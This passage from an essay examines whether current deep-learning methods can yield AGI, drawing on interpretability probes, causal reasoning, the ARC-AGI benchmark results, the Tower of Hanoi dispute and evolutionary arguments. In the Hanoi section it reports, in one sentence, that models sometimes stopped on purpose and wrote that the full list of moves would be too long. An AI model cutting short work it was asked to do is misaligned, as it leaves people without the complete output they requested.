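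The same month, a writer on LessWrong told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense. It then rejected most of the nonsense questions and still answered ordinary ones. GPT-3 can't have learned to do this from Hofstadter's article, which appeared after its training ended. It could evidently tell many absurd questions from sensible ones, but didn't use that ability unless asked to. This was a real fault in a system that people rely on for facts, but not the one Hofstadter diagnosed.

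Hofstadter, who had once thought AGI was centuries away, changed his mind within about a year. In a 2023 interview he described having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and said he expected AI to overtake humans. He still criticized GPT-4 that summer, writing in The Atlantic that an essay it had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. They didn't report testing this. Current models interpret the sentence correctly, but this proves little because they may have learned the answer from linguists, who have discussed the sentence since the 1980s. The models can also interpret new sentences of the same form, such as "The mayor is too vain to write to", which is stronger evidence.

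### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for a model of the world inside the network. One way is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain the fact in some form. To find out whether the network uses the fact, researchers change the numbers and see whether the network's output changes to match.

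In the classic experiment, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, similar in design to those behind chatbots, on 20 million randomly generated games of the board game Othello. Each game was a list of moves such as "E3", and the network was trained only to predict the next move. It never saw a board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization couldn't explain this, because the network did almost as well when the researchers left about a quarter of all possible games out of the training data.

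Probes could then read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal numbers with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered these numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions switched to the moves legal on the altered board. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

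The Othello result is strong evidence against the reasoning of Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The data contained only form, yet the network developed a working model of what the form was about. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and ordinary language is much messier.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama 2, a Meta language model trained on text. They fed it the names of nearly 40,000 places worldwide and trained a simple linear probe to predict each one's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For places left out of the probe's training, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation. The model's representations of place names were therefore arranged roughly like a map. The probe alone didn't show whether the model used this arrangement.

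In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a group of internal features that stood for Texas, although the sentence did not mention Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was evidently combining two facts (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) rather than repeating a familiar string of words.

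The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that its internal states partly track what words are about, regardless of language. But the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and Claude had learned from human feedback as well as text.

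Models of the world inside these networks can be badly flawed. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through New York. The networks gave nearly perfect directions, but the street maps implied by their answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A network can therefore perform very well on familiar cases without having a coherent model, as Marcus had suspected of chatbots. But one of the Othello networks the researchers tested did much better, so the taxi results don't show that every network lacks a coherent model.

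### Coconuts and the word "coconut"

Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still deny that the networks know what words mean. They argue that a network's internal states are not meanings, because nothing connects them to the world. In the Othello experiment, only the researchers knew that certain numbers stood for squares on a board.

Suppose someone relabelled a real copy of the game's board by swapping rows and columns, so that E3 became C5. Every legal game would still be legal, so the network could not work out from lists of moves which labelling the players were using. It could learn how the squares relate to each other, but not which physical square is E3. Similarly, the octopus might learn that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and contain a drinkable liquid. But if it has never seen hardness, palms or liquid, it might still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit.

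But people also use many words without being able to pick out what they refer to. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the difference. Perhaps a language model's words refer to things in a similar way, through the people who wrote its training text. A critic could answer that Putnam had at least seen trees. Philosophers have not settled the question, and researchers can't settle it with a probe.

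For AGI, the practical side of the problem is easier. A model trained on captioned photographs can learn to pick out the coconut, which Bender and Koller said the octopus could not do. Picking the right fruit would not show whether the model experiences anything, which is closer to Searle's question.

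## Whether current methods lack the mechanisms for reasoning and learning

Even a model with a good internal map of the world might be unable to use it on an unfamiliar problem. Many critics of deep learning (training networks with many layers) argue that it lacks a particular mechanism. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists arguments of this kind, all from 2019 or earlier. Two are about learning in general. One is that intelligence needs innate knowledge that engineers cannot supply, and the other is that networks need more data than anyone could collect. The rest are about abilities that networks are said to lack, such as using causal models, using symbolic rules, combining familiar parts in new ways (compositionality), and applying lessons from one task to another.

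AI Impacts notes that someone can resist the argument that current methods lack a necessary ability by arguing either that human-level AI doesn't need the ability or that current methods can produce it. After seven years, there is a good deal of evidence about whether current methods can produce such abilities.

### Rules and innate structure

In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2018) described ten limits of the method. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) covers most of them, including the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to even slightly different situations, and no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause. Marcus qualified most of them with "thus far". He wanted to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation and more built-in knowledge, not abandon them.

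The mechanism Marcus had in mind is the variable. The rule "repeat whatever you hear" works for a word nobody has heard before, because "whatever you hear" can stand for anything. In an example he had used since the 1990s, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but it is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, it answers 1110, whereas a person would copy the number correctly. The unit that produces the last digit has only been trained to output 0, and it doesn't use what the other units have learned about copying.

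Marcus also had evidence from infants. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants then paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern than to new syllables in the same pattern. They had evidently picked up the pattern itself, although they might have learned how to do this in their first seven months.

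In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks on a small artificial language of commands. The networks learned "jump", as well as "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations. But they carried out "jump twice" and similar commands correctly only about 1% of the time at best. This was very good evidence for Marcus's complaint about the networks of that time.

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples that broke long commands into shorter ones. The model then got at least 99% of the commands right, even on the version of the test with commands longer than any in the examples. In the same year researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism inside language models that does roughly what a variable does. When an item A that was followed by B appears again later in a text, the mechanism finds the earlier A and copies B. It works even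 on random sequences, where nothing memorized in training would help. The mechanism was learned by gradient descent rather than programmed. The models that learned it were transformers, a network design from 2017 that lets each position in a text draw on earlier ones.

Marcus described the networks of 2018 accurately, but this ability came from a new design and more training, without built-in symbols. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that such fixes are add-ons, because nothing in a network's architecture guarantees that a system able to handle one combination can handle the others. That is a good point if the aim is to explain why human thought is so systematic. For AGI, a guarantee would help, but people often rely on abilities that come without one. The complaint about data holds up better, since LLMs are still trained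 on far more text than any person could read.

### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, argued in 2018 that machine learning was stuck on the lowest of three levels of reasoning. The first level is association, which means making predictions from what one observes. The second is intervention, which means predicting what would happen if one did something. The third is counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if things had gone differently.

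Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one. Of the mild cases 80% recover, and of the severe cases 20%, whether or not they take a certain drug. But doctors give the drug mostly to mild cases, so 90% of the patients who take it are mild. The records then show

P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, the result would be

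P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The "do" marks an intervention. Only 26% of patients who don't take the drug recover, so the drug looks very effective even though it does nothing. If the records leave out how ill the patients were, adding a million more records won't correct the error. The third level is harder still, because a trial in which 50% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it can't show whether the drug does nothing or saves some patients and harms as many others.

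Pearl's mathematics is correct, but it may not limit LLMs, because it concerns a learner that has only passive observations and no causal assumptions. LLMs learn from text, which describes many experiments by other people, as the discussion of Fjelland's water pump noted. Pearl made much the same point in a 2023 interview with Amstat News, saying that the people who wrote LLMs' training text already had causal models.

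In 2023 Emre Kıçıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which used measurements of the quantities. The team also found that GPT-4 had memorised part of the test. A group led by Matej Zečević called such models "causal parrots", meaning that they repeat causal facts but cannot discover them.

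Unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test because there are no causal facts to repeat. Models now do well at these games, but to do so they needed the chance to act and training that made them good at using it.

### Intelligence as speed of learning

Chollet thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out some weights, the formula amounts to

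intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill gained × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what is built into the system, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered. If two programs play chess equally well, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A program that only looks up stored answers scores zero, because its generalisation difficulty is zero.

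*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about the definition. One speaker likes it very much, while another doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Aguilera Briones raises the more practical worry that a test built on the definition may measure a knack for one class of puzzle.

The puzzles come from Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A typical puzzle might go like this:

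- In the first pair, the "before" grid has a blue bar and a blue ring of eight cells around an empty one. In the "after" grid the ring is red. The rule might be "turn the largest shape red".
- In the second pair there is a ring of eight cells and a solid block of twelve. Only the ring turns red, so size isn't what matters. Perhaps exactly one ring changes each time.
- In the third pair there are two rings and a bar, and both rings turn red. The rule seems to be that shapes with a hole turn red.
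- The test grid has a closed rectangular frame and a large C. The C is open on one side, so it encloses nothing. The answer is a red frame and a blue C.

An answer is correct only if every cell is right. The puzzles need no language or facts, only notions that small children have, such as "object" and "inside". Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. A computer can try combinations of simple operations, but with 100 operations to choose from, there are 100 million possible four-step programs and 10^16 eight-step ones.

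### What happened to the three ARC tests

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by this kind of search. LLMs did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, though far larger and better, scored about 5% in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

That December OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. People averaged about 64% on a public set of the benchmark's puzzles. Chollet called the result a surprising and important leap and said o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model had. But he didn't think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said AGI would be here when nobody could devise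 tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He guessed that o3 worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning, similar to how earlier contestants had searched through programs.

He also predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles take several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds for each, compared with 30 for the older kind. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored only about 3%.

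The table gives the best results since then, from *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The cost fell too. According to ARC Prize, o3's score of 87.5% cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. Cheaper systems have since caught up in the yearly contest, where entries must run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

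Some of this success probably comes from practice rather than general ability. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. In one test, Gemini 3 referred to colours by ARC's code numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had evidently seen this type of puzzle before, even though the hidden puzzles themselves were new to it.

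ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to fix this by using games whose hidden versions differ from the public ones. Its scores need some care. If a typical person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores

(h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, so a score near zero does not mean that a model could do almost nothing. "Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. GPT-6 Astra beat the median human on 96% of levels, but that median includes only people who completed the level.

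Early on, LLMs were poor at these games. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that explored the possible moves systematically, without any learning. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in a preview of the test, much better than the LLM agents did.

Astra's leap in September depended partly on its harness, the software around a model that determines what it remembers and which tools it has. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down, while a second harness also keeps its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning setting at "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at the maximum setting. TNW also corrects its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the previous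 model's 7.8%. The previous model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

That is still a large improvement, and it seems reasonable to let a model remember its own thoughts, since the human players could. By contrast, one harness with a hand-made strategy raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, so most of the credit for that gain belongs to whoever wrote the strategy.

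Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Chollet had thought a leading model would take about a year to master the test, depending on how directly developers targeted it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex. It took about six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he then brought forward his forecast for AGI.

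A defender of his definition could say that Astra is not an efficient learner. The test counts actions within a game, but the formula divides by all of a system's priors and experience, which for Astra include an enormous amount of training. By that measure, Astra may still be far behind a child. But it's hard to say how to count what the child inherits from evolution, and an employer who wants a new task done would care mostly about how quickly the already trained system learns it.

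### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, when reasoning models were under a year old, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted puzzles they could make harder without changing the underlying logic. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

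To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has

2 × (moves for n − 1 disks) + 1 = 2^n − 1 moves.

Three disks take 7 moves, seven take 127 and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out all the moves, and a simulator checked them.

With few disks, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. With a moderate number, the reasoning models did better. Accuracy then fell sharply for both kinds, reaching zero by about ten disks. Near that point the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had plenty of room to reason more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The Apple team concluded that these models did not have a general ability to reason that holds up as problems grow.

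Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a reply with Claude Opus as co-author. He later said it began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. Models sometimes stopped on purpose, writing that the full list would be too long. Apple had also marked models wrong for failing to ferry six or more pairs of people across a river in another puzzle, which is impossible with the boat Apple specified.

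Neither objection explains the whole collapse. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use 64,000. In the river puzzle, the models already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved.

I find a duller explanation more convincing for much of the Hanoi result.

 A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish seven disks about 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time:

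0.999^127 ≈ 0.88, 0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36, 0.999^4,095 ≈ 0.02

Overall accuracy can therefore collapse even when the model's error rate per step stays the same. The Apple team could fairly answer that a system that really follows an algorithm doesn't make even one error in a thousand steps, and that such errors don't explain why the models stopped early.

Later tests support both sides. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river puzzle using only solvable versions, and the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still had difficulty at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. That November a team at Cognizant, an IT company, solved it for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Each call to the model proposed one move, several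 calls voted on each move, and the prompt supplied the strategy. The result shows that a reliable system can be built from unreliable steps, though its designers did the planning.

A model asked for a program instead of a list of moves can write a few lines of code that solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Most people would also rather write the program than list the million moves.

### Tools and symbols

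Marcus sees this use of code as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a July 2025 essay, he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated the approach because they did better when they could run programs.

He has a point, since a programming language is as symbolic as anything in AI. But he had wanted engineers to build symbol manipulation into the system, and here the network learned to write the programs itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. Even in the standard harness, which had no code tool, it made up a kind of algebraic shorthand to record where things were and what it planned to do.

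Symbolic methods also do surprisingly well when computation is scarce. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, compared with the network's winning score of 24%. Leading LLMs score three times as high, so a hand-built symbolic part is useful but evidently not necessary.

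### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has nearly the opposite complaint to Marcus's. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that exploit more computation eventually beat those that build in human knowledge, and supporters of scaling often quote it. But in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called LLMs a dead end. In his view, they also depend on human knowledge, because they learn to imitate what people wrote, and that text doesn't show what would have happened if the model had acted.

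Sutton wants a system that has a goal, acts, and corrects its predictions from the results for as long as it runs. The basic step in his approach is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

where α sets the speed of learning and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A version of his own example is a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes. Ten minutes later there is a traffic jam, and the driver now expects to need another 35. Putting minutes in place of reward, and taking γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate for the whole trip goes up from 30 to 31.5:

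30 + 0.1 × (10 + 35 − 30) = 31.5

The driver has learned something before getting home, and can go on learning on every trip.

An LLM normally stops learning when its developer releases it, in the sense that its parameters no longer change. It can use new information in its prompt, but it doesn't retain that information once the prompt is gone. Continuing to train it doesn't work well by itself, because networks tend to overwrite old material as they learn new material, and they can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early pairs to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline.

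Part of Sutton's complaint was out of date when he made it, because reasoning models do learn from the consequences of their attempts, at least where a computer can check the answer. His complaint that models don't learn after release still largely holds. Contestants in the 2024 ARC contest reached 53.5% by briefly retraining their networks on each puzzle, which shows that such learning is possible on a small scale. The usual substitute is to let a model keep notes, as Astra does.

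Notes may be enough for many jobs. An accountant who forgot everything overnight but kept superb files could still be useful. A violinist could not rely on notes because, as Dreyfus pointed out, much of what skilled people know can't be written down. Developers can also retrain a model every few months on what its predecessor did, which is slower than Sutton would like but does change the parameters. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says LLMs have made no progress at all on six problems, including generalisation and continual learning. That claim is no longer credible for generalisation, and it is somewhat exaggerated for continual learning.

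### What counts as a current method

Chollet's case shows that the answer depends on which methods count as "current". In the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". He seems to have been right about pre-training on its own. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest models without any reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after the test came out. Anyone who thought in 2023 that bigger versions of GPT-4 would be enough was wrong about this test.

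But the systems that did pass are LLMs with additional training. Reinforcement learning is decades older than ChatGPT, and researchers had found by 2022 that models do better when they write out their reasoning. AI Impacts counts a technique as current if it is already known and involves no "qualitatively new ideas". By that standard, o3 was mostly a clever and expensive combination of current methods, and LLMs, the supposed "off-ramp", were part of how the test was passed. Chollet can reply that searching through chains of reasoning is close to the program search he had recommended. Both descriptions are fair, so it would help if skeptics said beforehand whether the training on text, the network, or gradient descent itself would have to be replaced.

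In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models succeed only where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. Six months later, Astra mastered games designed to be unlike anything it knew. That is strong evidence against the claim about knowledge, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and doesn't mention training on such games. The claim about feedback is harder to judge from a game, because players can see when a level is over. ARC Prize says its games are closed worlds with fixed goals, and it is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

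## Whether general intelligence could appear without being designed

GPT-6 Astra learned the strategies it used in the ARC-AGI-3 games through training, and no programmer wrote them. According to the no-accident claim, a network may learn particular skills this way, but general intelligence will not appear as a by-product of building something else.

The best case against general intelligence appearing without being designed is that it must be very rare. Almost every possible program does nothing useful, and hardly any of the useful ones could do a wide variety of jobs. An engineer who doesn't know what makes a program intelligent would have to find one by luck, and a faster computer only allows more guesses per second. Brooks makes a similar point with a comparison to flight. Engineers got an aircraft to perch on a branch only after working out the equations of stalling.

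Brooks also suggested in Robohub that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, was perhaps the robot with the most will of its own. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt, it circles the spot until the sound fades. But it treats people like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had plenty of information about both. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect the two kinds of system, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. He expected that building machines with goals and a real understanding of the world would take thousands of people and, most likely, centuries.

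In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy argued that progress depends on new algorithms and concepts as well as on speed and memory. He pointed out that the most successful AI systems were all narrow. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a board, and Watson could not play chess. Engineers could add a switch that sends each task to the right specialized system, but most researchers thought this inadequate because people combine several kinds of thinking in a single task. Bundy expected a "zoo" of machines, each suited to its own job.

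This was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it fits AI in 2026 much less well, since a single LLM can answer quiz questions, translate, write software and prove theorems.

### What "by accident" could mean

The no-accident claim can mean that nobody will build an AGI without trying to. In 2014, when few people were trying, this was a good reason to doubt that AGI would arrive. Even if the claim is true, it gives little reason for doubt now, because several of the world's richest companies openly aim to build AGI and researchers have been connecting language models to robots since about 2022. The claim would matter again if those companies gave up, or if a product meant for something narrower turned out to be more general than its makers had realised.

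A stronger claim is that nobody will build an AGI without first understanding intelligence. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises an essay in which the physicist David Deutsch argued that AI is possible, but only after a major breakthrough in understanding how human cognition works. In a talk that Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he is right, more effort from AI companies will make little difference, because they are working on the wrong problem.

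Bundy made a weaker claim than Deutsch. He thought that a scientific understanding of human cognition would surely let people emulate it, which makes understanding sufficient for AGI but not necessary. He also borrowed an analogy from the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden. People understand how birds fly, but they travel in aeroplanes and helicopters because an accurate artificial bird would be too expensive and they don't need one. Bundy used this analogy to predict a variety of specialised machines. The analogy also suggests that engineers could build an intelligent machine without knowing how human intelligence works.

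The history of flight supports Brooks less than his example suggests. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but a good theory of how much lift a real wing produces came only in the following decade. They succeeded without a full theory by testing some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and thinking hard about control. AI developers are in a similar position. They can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as they add data and computation, but they can explain only a little of what goes on inside it.

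Louki Delis's essay *We Will Not Accidentally Create AGI* (2025) holds that models lack a sense of value. This is plausible for a network trained only to predict text, because predicting an outcome is different from preferring it. But reinforcement learning does make a model favour some outcomes over others. Whether the model then values anything may be partly a question about consciousness. A performance-based definition of AGI requires only that the model choose well. Nobody designed the human sense of value, which includes hunger and pain.

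The claim can also be that no individual ability appears unless someone trains for it. If that were true, developers would have to identify every component of general intelligence and train each one. This version is the easiest to test, because developers have published what they trained their models on and what the models turned out to be able to do.

### Evolution had no plan

Human intelligence is an obvious counterexample to the idea that only someone who understands intelligence can produce it. Evolution understands nothing, and it produced people. What remains is whether engineers can do something similar in a reasonable time. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the optimistic argument as follows:

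1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They accept the first step and are willing to grant the fourth. The third step needs separate evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution.

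One way to avoid relying on the engineers' ingenuity would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that animals have about 10^25 neurons between them at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. Squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year would therefore take

10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

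Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and they thought even a century of continued hardware progress would not close the gap.

Evolution was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because natural selection does not favour intelligence for its own sake. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of selection also acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer could skip most of this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

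By common estimates, the largest LLM training runs of 2025 used somewhat under 10^27 operations in total. Even the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range comes to more than 10^38 over the year. But LLMs learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so the gap doesn't show that engineers have beaten evolution by a factor of 10^11.

The second step of the argument has a subtler problem, because the existence of humans provides little evidence by itself about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1,000 of the planets that have life. Anyone who wonders about the odds will still find that it evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved nearly everywhere.

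Better evidence comes from facts that observers were not bound to find. Humans could not have existed without intelligent ancestors, but they could have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence because they developed signs of intelligence along separate evolutionary lines. Shulman notes in a set of slides that human-level intelligence could still be very rare for either of two reasons. The hard step might be the one from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's, or the worm-like common ancestor of all these animals might have had, by extraordinary luck, a nervous system that was easy to extend.

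How much the selection effect matters also depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Under the self-indication assumption, people should think it more likely that they live in a universe with many observers, which favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Others find this too convenient. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from selection effects loses some or all of its force, depending on which view is right. They think the evolutionary record should make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible, but on some assumptions the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

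So evolution refutes the claim that general intelligence needs a designer who understands it, but it doesn't show that engineers will get there soon.

### How training finds skills nobody asked for

Training a network is also a search without foresight, though it is much better directed than evolution. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every parameter. This weakens the argument from rarity. Generally intelligent networks may be extremely rare among all possible networks, but training starts with a bad network and improves it step by step rather than picking one at random.

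The developers choose the network's design, the data and the loss, but not the abilities that reduce the loss. Suppose the training text includes "347 + 286 =" followed by the answer. A model that can predict only that the answer has three digits might give each of the 900 possibilities an equal chance, for a loss of ln 900 ≈ 6.8. A model that can add would give nearly all the probability to 633, for a loss close to zero. Gradient descent therefore favours parameters that add, even though the developers never specified addition. The same is true of any skill that helps predict some of the text, provided the network can represent it and training finds it.

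For this reason, the claim that "nobody trained for it" needs some care. The developers may not have aimed at an ability even though the data contained many examples of it, as with addition. Sometimes the data contained hardly any examples, which makes the ability more impressive. People can also foresee a skill they never train for, so whether anyone expected the ability is a separate question.

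### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 to predict the text of millions of web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it began to learn other tasks "without any explicit supervision". On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples. It could also translate and summarise when prompted in the right way, with no further training, and OpenAI described these results as surprising. The translation was poor, but OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data, and only a little French remained.

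GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but was still trained to predict the next token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning.

The most informative tests used tasks too odd to be common on the web. In one, GPT-3 had to remove stray characters from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". It succeeded about 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with 100 examples. The task was harder for GPT-3 than it looks, because the model receives text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, not letter by letter. Brown and colleagues took this improvement as evidence that GPT-3 learned the task during the test, though they couldn't rule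 out similar material in its training data. GPT-3 failed almost completely at spelling words backwards, even with examples.

In-context learning is the best candidate for an undesigned ability that is also general, because it is a way of acquiring other abilities. But models before GPT-3 had already shown a weak form of it, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test whether it would get stronger in a larger model. So they expected the ability, though they did not train for it directly or know how it worked.

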